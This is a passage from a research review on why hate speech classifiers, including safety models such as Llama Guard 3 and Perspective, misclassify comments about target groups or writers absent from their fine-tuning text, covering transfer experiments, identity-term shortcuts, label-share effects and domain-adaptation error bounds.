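To test this directly, they built a corpus for each category and repeated the experiment. F1 sometimes fell by almost half when a classifier trained on one category was tested on another. Transfer was worst from race or religion to gender and sexuality. The losses were smaller between race and religion, and Ludwig and colleagues even found that a model trained on race beat one trained on religion at labelling texts about religion.

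Yoder and colleagues suggest that attackers don't clearly separate race from religion. They treat Muslims and Arabs as one group, for example, and attack Jews over both religion and supposed racial traits. Overlap between the corpora may also explain some of the transfer between race and religion. A comment whose target fitted two categories went into both corpora, so the training data for race may have included some attacks on religious groups. Such comments were uncommon, according to the paper, but they would make transfer look better than it is.

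How well a classifier does on a missing group depends on how similar that group is to the groups in the fine-tuning text. A classifier fine-tuned on attacks on Muslims and Black people is probably better prepared for attacks on Jews than for attacks on trans people. The experiment does not cover disability or age, because neither had enough hateful comments in all four datasets.

#### Social power

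Some theorists argue that hate against powerful groups is a different kind of speech because it does not follow a history of oppression. Yoder and colleagues therefore sorted the groups by social power in Europe and North America. They classed white people, men, Christians and some smaller categories, such as police officers and rich people, as dominant, and groups such as women, Muslims and disabled people as marginalised.

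Classifiers lost less performance between these two corpora than between demographic categories, particularly when they were trained on hate against marginalised groups. The researchers conclude that a group's power shapes the language of hate against it less than its demographic category does. Two features of the comparison weaken that conclusion. The marginalised corpus has 168,904 training comments and the dominant one has 7,952, which would favour the classifier trained on the larger corpus. Each corpus also mixes race, religion and gender, so a classifier trained on either has already seen attacks of all three kinds. If category matters most, we would expect a small loss for this reason alone.

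Yoder and colleagues avoided the difference in size in a second experiment. They removed the hate against dominant groups from each of seven datasets, replaced it with other comments, and measured the effect on accuracy. As a control, they did the same with hate against non-dominant groups that appeared about as often. Removing hate against dominant groups significantly improved accuracy on two of the seven datasets. Removing hate against the control groups also improved accuracy on two, and reduced it on one. Hate against dominant groups does not seem to reduce a classifier's accuracy any more than hate against other groups does.

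### Could size or duplicates explain the drop?

Yoder and colleagues doubt that the unequal sizes of their corpora mattered much, because classifiers trained on small corpora still did well on other groups in the same category.

A classifier trained on the race corpus (71,024 comments) did much worse on comments about gender and sexuality than one trained on the gender and sexuality corpus (63,032 comments). The race classifier had more training data, so a shortage of data cannot explain the gap.

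Comparing a single classifier's results on two test sets also avoids the problem of training set size, because the amount of training data is the same in both tests. But comments about the second group may be harder for any classifier.

Duplicated comments are harder to dismiss. Yoder and colleagues may have repeated some hateful comments before they split the data. If they did, and if the split was random and every hateful comment from one dataset appeared twice, about 60% of that dataset's hateful comments in the test set would also be in the training set, because 60% of all comments went there. One dataset supplies a quarter of the hateful comments, so about 15% of all hateful test comments would also be in the training set.

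Now suppose the classifier has a recall of 0.70 and gets every one of those repeated comments right. Its recall on the remaining comments, r, follows from:

0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × r = 0.70

This gives r ≈ 0.65, so the duplicates would have added 5 points to recall, which is small compared with a drop from above 0.70 to below 0.40. But if three of the four datasets were doubled, 45% of the hateful test comments would have a duplicate, and r would be only 0.45. In that extreme case, duplicates could account for most of the apparent loss.

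The extreme case is less likely because it requires the classifier to memorise every repeated comment, and DistilBERT here learned in very small steps and stopped when its performance on held-back comments no longer improved. If those held-back comments also contained duplicates, stopping early would have limited memorisation less. Comments about two groups also make the extreme case less likely, because they raise the scores on supposedly unseen groups. An attack on Asian women, for example, belongs to two corpora, so it may be in the training text of one and the test text of the other. The corpora are public, and counting the repeated texts on each side of the split would settle the question.

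Duplicates within a group inflate a classifier's score on the group it was fine-tuned on, but they don't affect the comparison between two other groups. They therefore cannot explain why a classifier does better on some unseen groups than on others. This makes the finding about race, religion and gender more secure than the estimate of how far scores drop on unseen groups.

No one appears to have repeated this ten-group design with a larger model. The 30-point loss comes from a small 2022-era classifier fine-tuned on a single group, so it is a poor forecast of how much accuracy a current model fine-tuned on twenty groups would lose.

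### More groups in the fine-tuning text

If a classifier fine-tuned on text about one group transfers badly to others, covering more groups should help with those still missing. In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about topics such as misogyny, racism and xenophobia. They fine-tuned BERT-type models on different hate speech datasets and compared how well each model captured knowledge specific to a topic and knowledge common to all topics. Detection was more reliable when the combined datasets covered more topics beyond their own domain. The study is indirect evidence about missing groups, because a topic is broader than a target group and datasets on the same topic often follow different annotation rules.

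*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training set that covers 34 identity groups almost evenly. Eight language models wrote the posts, each in the voice of an invented character, and six automatic judges voted on the labels. On groups that classifiers tend to detect poorly, models fine-tuned on all 34 groups did better than models fine-tuned only on the group being tested. Posts about other groups evidently help, but the advantage may come largely from volume, since the full set has 67,452 posts and a single group contributes about 2,000. Both training sets also included the group being tested, so the comparison does not measure performance on unseen groups.

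Zhang and colleagues also show that coverage is uneven in HateXplain, a standard dataset. The three most common groups account for 44.4% of the labelled instances and the ten least common for 2.7%. A classifier fine-tuned on HateXplain is therefore trained on some posts about each of those ten groups, but only a few.

#### Differences between groups in current models

Large safety models are still more accurate on some groups than others. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 7,838 machine-written posts about the same 34 groups. Its F1 was 85.5% overall, but it ranged from 92.8% on posts about Christians to 73.8% on posts about men and 63.5% on posts about straight people. Among categories, F1 was highest for religion, at 89.6%, and lowest for sexuality, at 78.3%.

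The researchers sorted the test posts by group, but not the text Llama Guard was trained on, so these differences don't isolate the effect of a group being missing from that text. A low score may reflect missing examples, difficult posts or a disagreement about whether insults to straight people are hate speech. F1 also depends on the share of hateful posts, which can vary between groups.

Testing the same sentences for every group, with only the group's name changed, removes differences in how difficult each group's examples are. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applied this test to four recent large models, using templates from HateCheck and seven groups. Changing only the identity term reversed the classification in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more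 often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 points for GLM. For all other groups, the differences in missed hate were too small to distinguish from chance.

Women are one of the most common targets in hate speech datasets, so the groups with the highest error are not always the rarest. These models were not trained with any group deliberately held out, and the test's templates leave out the stereotypes specific to each group. Within those limits, the test suggests that a group's name alone now has a modest effect on the best models.

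### A new target without correct labels

In *Evaluating Hate Speech Detection to Unseen Target Groups*, Negretti and Raimundo (2024) studied hate against Slavic people after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a real case of an unseen group rather than one created by holding a familiar group out of a dataset. They collected 1,021,221 tweets from January 2022 to April 2023 that contained "russia", "ukraine", "putin", "zelensky" or "war".

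An existing hate speech classifier flagged 58,195 of the tweets, or 6%. This cannot be turned into an error rate because nobody had labelled the tweets by hand. The figure would be too low if the classifier missed most of the hate against Slavic people, and too high if it flagged angry but legitimate remarks about the war.

The researchers then ran a second classifier, trained on ToxiGen, on 10,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged tweets. ToxiGen is a set of machine-written statements about 13 groups, none of them Slavic. The researchers hid the grammatical subject of each sentence and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. The table compares the result with those for two of the groups in ToxiGen.

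| Text about | Unchanged | Became hateful | Became harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinos | 67.0% | 28.4% | 4.6% |
| People with mental disorders | 64.8% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| The war, from the Slavic dataset | 92.7% | 6.0% | 1.3% |

Negretti and Raimundo think the classifier probably has little information about Slavic people, so words that refer to them rarely trigger a hateful label. A simpler explanation is that hiding a sentence's subject doesn't always remove an identity term. ToxiGen's statements are about groups, so the subject is often the group's name, but in a tweet about the war it may be "I", "Putin" or "the west".

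Hiding group names turned harmless labels into hateful ones much more often than the reverse, perhaps because a sentence with a missing subject is unusual input for the classifier. If the names of familiar groups triggered hateful labels, hiding them should mostly have had the opposite effect. The experiment shows that masking affects the two kinds of text differently, but it does not measure how many attacks on Slavic people go undetected. With a few thousand hand-labelled tweets from the collection, researchers could measure both error rates for this group, which became a prominent target after many of the standard datasets had been collected.

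### Groups missing as writers

The missing groups discussed so far were the subjects of comments. Fine-tuning text can also lack writing by members of a group, and the classifier may then misread the way they ordinarily write. The evidence here is more about related problems than about writers missing from the fine-tuning text.

#### African American English

Hartmann and colleagues give the misclassification of African American English, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, as an example of over-moderation. But its writers are not necessarily an unseen group. Fine-tuning text from Twitter probably includes many of their posts, and the errors may come from the labels.

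The corpora of Yoder and colleagues contain a hint of this. Two of the three words most typical of hate against Black people were spellings of the n-word ending in "-a" or "-as", which many Black speakers use among themselves without hostility. Some of those comments may be real attacks, but others may be friendly or neutral posts that an annotator misread, especially since one annotator's vote was enough to label a HateXplain post hateful. A link between a dialect and the hateful label is a spurious correlation, as described in the first section, and the classifier learns it even though the dialect's writers are present in the fine-tuning text.

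Large language models also react to the dialect itself. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which prejudice against African American English affected models' judgements about employability and criminality, even after training had reduced their openly expressed bias. That study measures discrimination between dialects, but does not compare a model trained on text in that dialect with one that was not.

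#### People learning English

Marcuzzi and colleagues studied grammatical mistakes made by people learning English as a second language. They inserted mistakes in determiners, prepositions, verbs and spelling into three standard tests of social bias, in the proportions found in learners' writing. They then gave the original and altered tests to five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights.

In one of the tests, the model must decide which of two people, such as a doctor or a nurse, a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the model's accuracy when the answer fits a gender stereotype minus its accuracy when the answer contradicts it. Learners typically make mistakes in 10–20% of words. With mistakes in 20% of words, the score rose by 2.6 to 4.4 points for all five models. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score rose from 29.2 to 31.8, and that of the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 6.7 to 10.4. Results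 on the other two tests were less regular. Preposition mistakes had the largest and most consistent effect on stereotyping.

This measures stereotyping, and no group of writers was held out. However, fine-tuning the models on sentences with mistakes reduced the extra bias. A shortage of such sentences in the original training may therefore be part of the cause, although the pretraining data certainly included a great deal of learners' English.

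The closest example of actual classifier errors that Marcuzzi and colleagues cite is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, in which detectors of machine-written text wrongly flagged essays by non-native writers. Liang and colleagues attributed these false positives to the essays' more predictable wording. That explanation does not depend on the group's absence from the training text, because a detector that uses predictable wording as a sign of machine writing could make the same mistake after training on thousands of learners' essays.

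#### Text by one group only

Garimella, Amarnath and Mihalcea (2022), in *Demographic-Aware Language Model Fine-tuning as a Bias Mitigation Technique*, came closer to controlling who wrote the text. They continued BERT's word-prediction training on 50,000 texts by men or 50,000 texts by women, taken from blogs in one experiment and Reddit in another. They call this fine-tuning, but the texts had no task labels, so it is additional pretraining in this report's terms.

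They then measured how much more strongly BERT associated men than women with careers rather than family, where zero means no difference. The original model scored 0.29. It scored 0.52 after training on blogs by men and 0.26 after training on blogs by women. After training on Reddit text, it scored 0.50 with men's writing and 0.32 with women's, so women's writing also raised the score there, but by much less.

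The results for race were inconsistent between web pages and Reddit. The researchers sorted text by the writer's region and measured whether BERT linked European American or African American names and terms with pleasant words. On web pages, text from Africa gave the lowest score of the five regions, 0.14, compared with 0.23 for the original BERT. On Reddit, text from Africa gave the highest score, 0.36, and text from North America gave the lowest, 0.17. Region is also a crude proxy for race, since African Americans live in North America.

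Garimella and colleagues gave each version of BERT extra text from one group and none from the others, so they controlled which writers were missing from that stage. But all versions were pretrained on the same original text, and the researchers never turned them into classifiers. Their scores show that the identity of the writers can change a model's associations, but they don't measure how often a classifier built on that model would flag a harmless comment by a woman.

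#### Groups held out as readers

Two recent studies leave some groups out when they fine-tune large models, but these are groups of readers. *PHORECAST* (2025) trained a Llama model to predict how individuals respond to public health messages. For women aged 25 to 34, a group missing from the training data, the share of predictions within two points of the person's real answer rose from 56.2% before training to 72.9% after it. Training on other people's responses clearly helped, but there is no matching figure for a model also trained on women of that age, so how much leaving them out affected accuracy remains unknown.

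In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models to predict whether a particular annotator would find a text offensive. They gave some versions the annotator's demographic profile. One test held demographic groups of annotators out of training, but it measured how well a model predicts people's opinions, not how often a classifier mislabels a text.

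In their data, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of annotators' disagreement about the same text. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. On average, leaving out a group of annotators should therefore change few of a classifier's labels. However, these averages cover all kinds of text, and the effect could be larger for comments about the missing group.

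## Why does skewed text cause errors on groups it never mentions?

A classifier learns from comments about seen groups which words are abusive, which identity terms appear with hate, what share of comments are hateful, and which insults are used against which targets. All of this affects how it labels comments about unseen groups. The formula in the first section, which splits a label's probability into three factors, shows where each kind of learning can go wrong.

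### Splitting the probability

The formula that Yang and colleagues use follows from two standard rules. Write c for a comment's core features, such as a threat or an insult, and g for the group it is about. Bayes' theorem gives:

P(label | c, g) = P(c, g | label) × P(label) / P(c, g)

The chain rule splits the two joint probabilities:

P(c, g | label) = P(c | label) × P(g | label, c)

P(c, g) = P(c) × P(g | c)

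Substituting these into the first line gives the core factor, the group factor and the label factor, in that order:

P(label | c, g) = [P(c | label) / P(c)] × [P(g | label, c) / P(g | c)] × P(label)

*Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (2022) had earlier made the same split for image datasets, calling the group factor "attribute bias" and the label factor "class bias".

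As the first section showed, the group factor r, defined by r × P(g | c) = P(g | label, c), has no single value for an unseen group. If the fine-tuning text contains no comments about disabled people, both probabilities are zero, and every r satisfies r × 0 = 0. Two classifiers can therefore fit the fine-tuning text equally well and give comments about disabled people opposite labels.

A neural network still scores text about groups that its fine-tuning text never mentioned. It represents the word "disabled", for example, as a vector, a list of numbers that comes mostly from pretraining, and its weights turn that vector into part of the score. Fine-tuning fitted those weights to words such as "women" and "Muslims", so the score depends on how the weights extrapolate to the vector for "disabled".

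Odds make the possible outcomes easier to compare. Dividing the formula for "hateful" by the one for "harmless" cancels the denominators:

odds = [P(c | hateful) / P(c | harmless)] × [P(g | hateful, c) / P(g | harmless, c)] × [P(hateful) / P(harmless)]

In the invented example, the label part is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. If we ignore c, the group part is 9.3 for Muslims, 0.47 for women and exactly 1 for Jewish people. The table covers two comments about disabled people. The harmless comment uses wording that is half as common in hateful comments as in harmless ones. The hateful comment uses wording that is three times as common in hateful comments. For each comment, the table gives the classifier's probability of "hateful", depending on which seen group the classifier treats disabled people like.

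| Disabled people treated like | Before the wording counts | Harmless comment | Hateful comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 80% | 67% | 92% |
| Jewish people | 30% | 18% | 56% |
| Women | 17% | 9% | 38% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the top row contains a false positive and the bottom row a false negative. The fine-tuning text is the same in all three rows.

### Four mechanisms

| What the classifier learns | Factor | Example comment | Predicted error |
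|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary of abuse against seen groups | Core | "They only fake it for the parking spaces." | False negative |
| Identity terms that accompany hate | Group | "My deaf neighbour plays the drums." | False positive, if "deaf" is represented like a term tied to hate |
| Share of hateful labels | Label | "Here they come again, wanting more." | False negative, if hate is more common in use than in training |
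| Insults paired with particular targets | Group, given the insult | "Wheelchair users are parasites." | False negative |

Researchers have tested how vocabulary and insult–target pairings affect classification of groups absent from the fine-tuning text. The evidence about identity terms and label shares comes from groups that appear in that text, groups whose presence in the training data is unknown, or tasks unrelated to demographic groups.

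### The vocabulary of abuse

If people attack the unseen group in words that never occur in the fine-tuning text, the core factor also becomes 0/0, so the assumption that it stays the same between training and use fails.

Many of the words used in hate speech are specific to one target group. Yoder and colleagues used a statistical model to find the words most over-represented in hate against each group, compared with the whole collection. Most were identity terms or slurs, but the top ten also included "oven" and "gas" for Jews, "terrorist" and "bomb" for Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for LGBTQ+ people. None of these words would help a classifier recognise the complaint about parking spaces.

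People apply other stereotypes to several groups. When Jin and colleagues had a language model extract stereotypes from machine-written hateful sentences, "drain on the economy" came up for both disabled people and immigrants, and "attention seeking" for both trans people and women. Fine-tuning a classifier on attacks against immigrants could therefore help it recognize attacks on disabled people.

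Mild stereotypes may be harder to carry over. Jin and colleagues scored each sentence for how warm and how competent it made the group seem, then sorted the sentences into ten clusters. Perspective was more accurate on clusters with extreme scores than on those near neutral. Some hateful sentences about women and disabled people scored very low on competence but fairly high on warmth, which fits patronising remarks such as "Bless them, they shouldn't have to worry about voting."

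Fine-tuning text is more likely to leave out some groups' vocabulary than others'. Of the 492 datasets of hateful communication reviewed in *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024), 38% covered race, 35% gender and 32% religion, but few covered age, disability or class.

Patterns a classifier learns from comments about some groups can also cause false positives on comments about others. Hateful comments are usually angry or disgusted, so a classifier may learn to treat negative emotion as a sign of hate. Jin and colleagues tested this on 523 harmless sentences that expressed negative emotions, many of them objections to hate. HateBERT labelled only 32% correctly, compared with 91% of harmless sentences that expressed positive emotions. Perspective labelled 83% of the negative ones correctly, and the larger Llama Guard 3 labelled 94% correctly. A classifier that never saw a comment about deaf people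 could make the same error on a parent's comment such as "It makes me furious how people treat my deaf son."

#### A test with new groups and new insults

The large models fine-tuned by Calabrese and colleagues handled unfamiliar insults well. The researchers built a synthetic training set, U-PLEAD, from phrases that annotators marked in PLEAD, the dataset of real posts described in the previous section. Language models generated 364,261 posts in which every target appears equally often with every kind of insult, threat and comparison.

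Some of the researchers' test posts combined a new target with insults from U-PLEAD, while others combined a new target with insults that U-PLEAD lacked. For models fine-tuned only on U-PLEAD, the second kind was barely harder:

| Model | Output | New target, familiar insult | New target, new insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Label only | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Marked phrases | 55.1 | 54.0 |
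| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Label only | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Marked phrases | 53.4 | 50.9 |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The pretraining data probably included most of the insults, so their absence from the fine-tuning text mattered little. However, the test took its insults from attacks on other groups, so it provides little evidence about stereotypes specific to Ukrainians or pregnant people, which a classifier is most likely to miss.

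### Identity terms as a signal of hate

*SS-BERT* (2021) summarises the early evidence that classifiers use identity terms as a shortcut. One earlier study found that these terms appeared much more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Another found that a BERT classifier gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to the words around them.

The shortcut affects an unseen group only if it also spreads to words for that group. If the fine-tuning text ties "Muslim" to hate and never mentions Sikhs, the classifier might flag "My Sikh neighbour plays the drums" as hateful because pretraining gave "Muslim" and "Sikh" similar vectors. If the text instead tied "Muslim" to harmless comments, the same spread would make the classifier miss hateful comments about Sikhs (false negatives).

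#### Scores raised or lowered by a name

The name-swapping test by Jin and colleagues, described earlier, measures the shortcut most clearly. All five classifiers they tested gave higher hate scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower ones to sentences about women and disabled people. ToxDect's scores shifted the most, even though its developers had trained it specifically to reduce such bias. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 showed less bias than the smaller one.

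The researchers then estimated how many errors this shift causes. They subtracted each group's average shift from the classifier's scores on a separate set of more natural sentences. Perspective's results changed as follows:

| Hateful sentences about | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 55% | 75% |
| Women | 62% | 78% |
| Immigrants | 58% | 69% |
| Muslims | 95% | 94% |
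| Gay people | 95% | 86% |

The correction shrank the gap between Muslims and disabled people from 40 points to 19, so about half of the gap came from a shift caused by the group's name alone. Precision on disabled people fell only from 98% to 96%. On sentences about gay people, Perspective caught less hate after the correction, but its precision rose from 90% to 99%. The correction had little effect on ToxDect and Llama Guard 3, whose scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1.

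It is unclear which groups these classifiers' training data covered, so the study shows that a name can shift the score, but not that the shift spread from one group to another.

Perspective still makes the kind of false positive that Borkan and colleagues found in its early version. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), it correctly flagged 87 hateful samples about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one that begins "Gay people are awesome". About 85% of its flags for this group were wrong. The paper suggests that the cause is the history of "gay" as an insult in online forums. If so, the training data did include gay people, but with misleading examples.

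Newer models make fewer errors of this kind. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* also measured false positives in its four large models, and one of them, GLM, flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 errors on Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. On sentences that were identical except for the group, the gap between Black people and other groups fell to 3.6 percentage points. These models followed written instructions and were not fine-tuned on hate speech examples for the test, so a classifier fine-tuned on skewed text could still do worse.

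#### Does the shortcut spread to similar words?

The evidence that bias spreads comes from product reviews. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, filtered training reviews so that every review mentioning a given concept had the same kind of label. Among shoe reviews that mentioned colour, for example, they kept only the positive ones. DistilBERT's bias towards positive ratings for reviews that mentioned colour rose from 1.4 to 15.0 points. Bias moved in the expected direction for five of the six concepts they tested in shoe and film reviews.

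They also found that words for the same concept, such as "teal" and "maroon", had similar vectors in the fine-tuned model. This could explain how a classifier extends a shortcut to a word it never saw in fine-tuning. They illustrate this with a review of a "Thai steak", which a model labels positive because the training reviews about other food were positive. But the bias scores cover all test reviews that mention a concept, whether or not its words appeared in fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't isolate spread to new words.

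Another experiment found no spread between the close synonyms "movie" and "film". In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on them. Before fine-tuning, the words with vectors closest to that of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards, the closest were words like "disappointing" and "flawed". When the researchers made every comment containing "people" toxic in another dataset, the vector for "people" moved from near "citizens" to near "idiots".

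A model trained on unfiltered data scored each word's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning. The average change in score was 67.4 points for "movie" but only 0.03 for "film", so the vector for "film" did not move towards negative words as the vector for "movie" did.

This counts against the idea that a shortcut automatically spreads to every similar word. It is weaker evidence about unseen groups, because "film" probably appeared in both positive and negative training reviews, which would have kept its meaning stable. An unseen identity term has no such examples. Also, the score describes a word's neighbours, so a classifier could still mislabel sentences that contain the word.

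No later study appears to have repeated either experiment with identity terms. The direct test would be to fine-tune a model on text that ties one group's name to hate and leaves out a similar group, then count the false positives on harmless sentences about the omitted group.

### The share of hateful labels

A classifier also learns how common hateful comments are. The output layer has a constant term that it adds to every comment's score. Training adjusts this constant to reduce the usual loss, −log P(correct label). The derivative of the average loss with respect to the constant is:

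average predicted probability of "hateful" − share of hateful labels

At the minimum, this is zero, so the average prediction on the fine-tuning text equals the share of hateful labels, which is 30% in the invented example.

In that example, 50% of the reported comments are hateful. Correcting for this would multiply the odds by (0.50/0.50)/(0.30/0.70), or 2.33. A comment that the classifier scores at 0.40 would move to 0.61, above the 0.50 threshold. Without the correction, the classifier misses every hateful comment that scores between 0.30 and 0.50.

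The correction is the same for all groups, but it matters most when the other evidence is weak. A clear threat may be 50 times as common in hateful comments as in harmless ones, so it scores above 0.5 with or without the correction. "Here they come again, wanting more" has no such wording. If the group is also unfamiliar, the classifier has little evidence except the 30% rate of hateful comments it learned from the other groups, so it labels the comment harmless. In PLEAD, 75% of the posts are hateful, so a classifier fine-tuned on it would start from 0.75 and tend to make false positives instead.

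*Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* describes the label factor as easy to fix with logit adjustment, which shifts the scores to offset the label shares in training. The developer still needs to know what share of the text is hateful where the classifier is used. For a group that becomes a target after a news event, that share may be unknown and may change from week to week.

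The share of hateful training examples cannot explain the losses that Yoder and colleagues found between groups, because they fixed it at 30%. They fixed it because a 2019 study by Swamy and colleagues had found that classifiers transfer better to other datasets when more of their training examples are hateful. No study appears to have varied this share while leaving a demographic group out of the training data, so its effect on unseen groups is inferred from the arithmetic.

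### Familiar insults with new targets

A classifier may detect an insult aimed at one group but miss it when it is aimed at another. The group factor in the formula depends on c as well as g, so it is undefined whenever a group never occurs with a particular insult, even if both are common separately. Calabrese and colleagues give the example of comparisons to terrorists, which are mostly aimed at Muslims. A classifier that has seen this comparison only with Muslims may learn the combination of the two instead of the insult itself.

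To test this on threats, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B to mark threatening phrases, on either PLEAD or an equally large sample of U-PLEAD, and tested each version on both datasets. The scores are F1 on the marked words.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on U-PLEAD |
|---|---|---|
| PLEAD | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| U-PLEAD | 73.0 | 76.1 |

The model fine-tuned on PLEAD lost 17 points on U-PLEAD, even though every threat in that test had appeared in its training posts. Most of its errors were threats it missed. It marked "should be shot" as a threat in a post that attacks lesbians, but not in one about Indigenous Australians. The second post is also worded as a report of what "some people believe", so the posts differ in more than their target. Synthetic posts often join unrelated phrases, which may also have made threats harder to detect.

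The targets in this test were groups seen in training, because U-PLEAD takes its targets from PLEAD. In a further experiment on unseen groups, Calabrese and colleagues replaced 75% of the PLEAD training examples with U-PLEAD posts. If fixed pairs of insults and targets cause errors on unseen groups, breaking up the pairs should reduce those errors.

| Model | Output | New target, U-PLEAD insult | New target, other insult | PLEAD target, other insult |
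|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Label only | +2.8 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Marked phrases | +3.9 | +2.0 | −0.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Label only | +1.0 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Marked phrases | +2.2 | +2.4 | −0.9 |

All eight changes on new targets are gains, while three of the four on familiar targets are losses. Each gain alone is small enough to be chance, and the gains are again not independent. The pattern suggests that fixed pairs cause some errors on unseen groups, perhaps a few points, but breaking up the pairs left most errors in place.

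#### When the pattern is in the grammar

Fine-tuning text can also lead a classifier to associate hate with one kind of sentence. In *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) studied a dataset whose creators had searched Twitter for sentences in which gay people, Jews, Muslims or women are the subject of a negative verb. A typical example is "ALL women blab on social media." A classifier trained on such sentences might miss the same idea in another form, such as "Ever tried telling a woman a secret?"

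The researchers trained three classifiers on this dataset and tested them on tweets with more varied grammar. They split the hateful test tweets into those about the four groups in the training data and those about any other group. The scores are macro-averaged F1.

| Classifier | Original dataset | Varied tweets, seen groups | Varied tweets, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
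| Random forest | 70.6 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 65.3 | 57.4 |

Testing on varied tweets about the same groups lowered F1 by 8 to 18 points, and switching to other groups lowered it by another 2 to 8. Parent and colleagues conclude that the change of groups contributes to the drop but is not its main source. When they added a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data, F1 on the rest rose to between 65 and 71, so the tweets were not impossibly hard to classify.

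Grammar may not explain all of the remaining drop. Nearly all the non-hateful tweets in the varied set were otherwise abusive, which makes them easy to confuse with hate against a group. Replacing them with harmless tweets did not restore the scores, but different annotators labelled the two datasets, which may also have contributed to the drop. The share of hateful tweets is an unlikely cause because it was similar in both datasets, at 57% and about 50%. A classifier that uses a pretrained language model might recognise a familiar idea in new grammar more easily than these three, which do not use one.

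#### The same insult, read differently

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* found a related error in current models by comparing the reasons they gave for their labels. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate against a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women. The reasons a model gives may not reflect how it reached the label, but the labels themselves differed.

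Women are seldom an unseen group, so the cause may be that complaints about women in the training text are perhaps more often about a particular person. With a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's excess of missed hate against women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, which could be chance.

When a classifier works from written instructions, those instructions can also leave out a group. Hy4's excess of missed hate against immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points when the definition in its instructions did not mention them. It missed 13 sentences that it had previously flagged, and the explanation it generated was that the definition did not list immigrants.

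## Can the error on an unseen group be bounded in advance?

A developer with no labelled comments about a group can't measure a classifier's errors on it, or guarantee that they stay below some limit without making assumptions about the new comments. As the previous section showed, two classifiers can fit the fine-tuning text equally well and still give opposite labels to comments about disabled people. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, make the same point about changes in data generally. Most published bounds either are too loose to help with an unseen group or rest on an assumption that such a group violates.

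### The standard bound

The usual starting point is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier h that learns from one distribution, the source S, and then labels text from another, the target T. Here S is the fine-tuning text and T is comments about the unseen group. (This use of "target" has nothing to do with target groups.) For every h in a family of classifiers H, with high probability:

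ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ + sampling term

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target texts that h labels wrongly.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two distributions. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of S and some share of T. The divergence is twice the largest possible difference between those shares, so it runs from 0 to 2.
- λ is the error on S plus the error on T of the one classifier in H for which this sum is lowest.
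- The sampling term allows for estimating the divergence from a limited number of texts.

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On the new text, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new text is at most ½ d higher than on the source text. On the source text, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up these rates gives the bound.

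A developer can estimate the divergence by training a second classifier to tell source texts from target texts. This requires comments about the new group, but no hate speech labels. If the second classifier mislabels a fraction *a* of the source texts and a fraction *b* of the target texts, half the divergence in the sample is at least 1 − *a* − *b*.

This divergence is large for unseen groups. Comments about disabled people contain words like "wheelchair" and "deaf" that are rare elsewhere, so a classifier can easily tell them from other comments. If it mislabels 10% of each kind of text, half the divergence is at least 0.80. With an error of 0.10 on seen groups and a λ of 0.05, the bound on the unseen group's error is then at least 95%, while random guessing would give an error of 50%. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that when some classifier separates the two kinds of text perfectly, the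 bound is always vacuous, meaning that it doesn't rule out any error rate.

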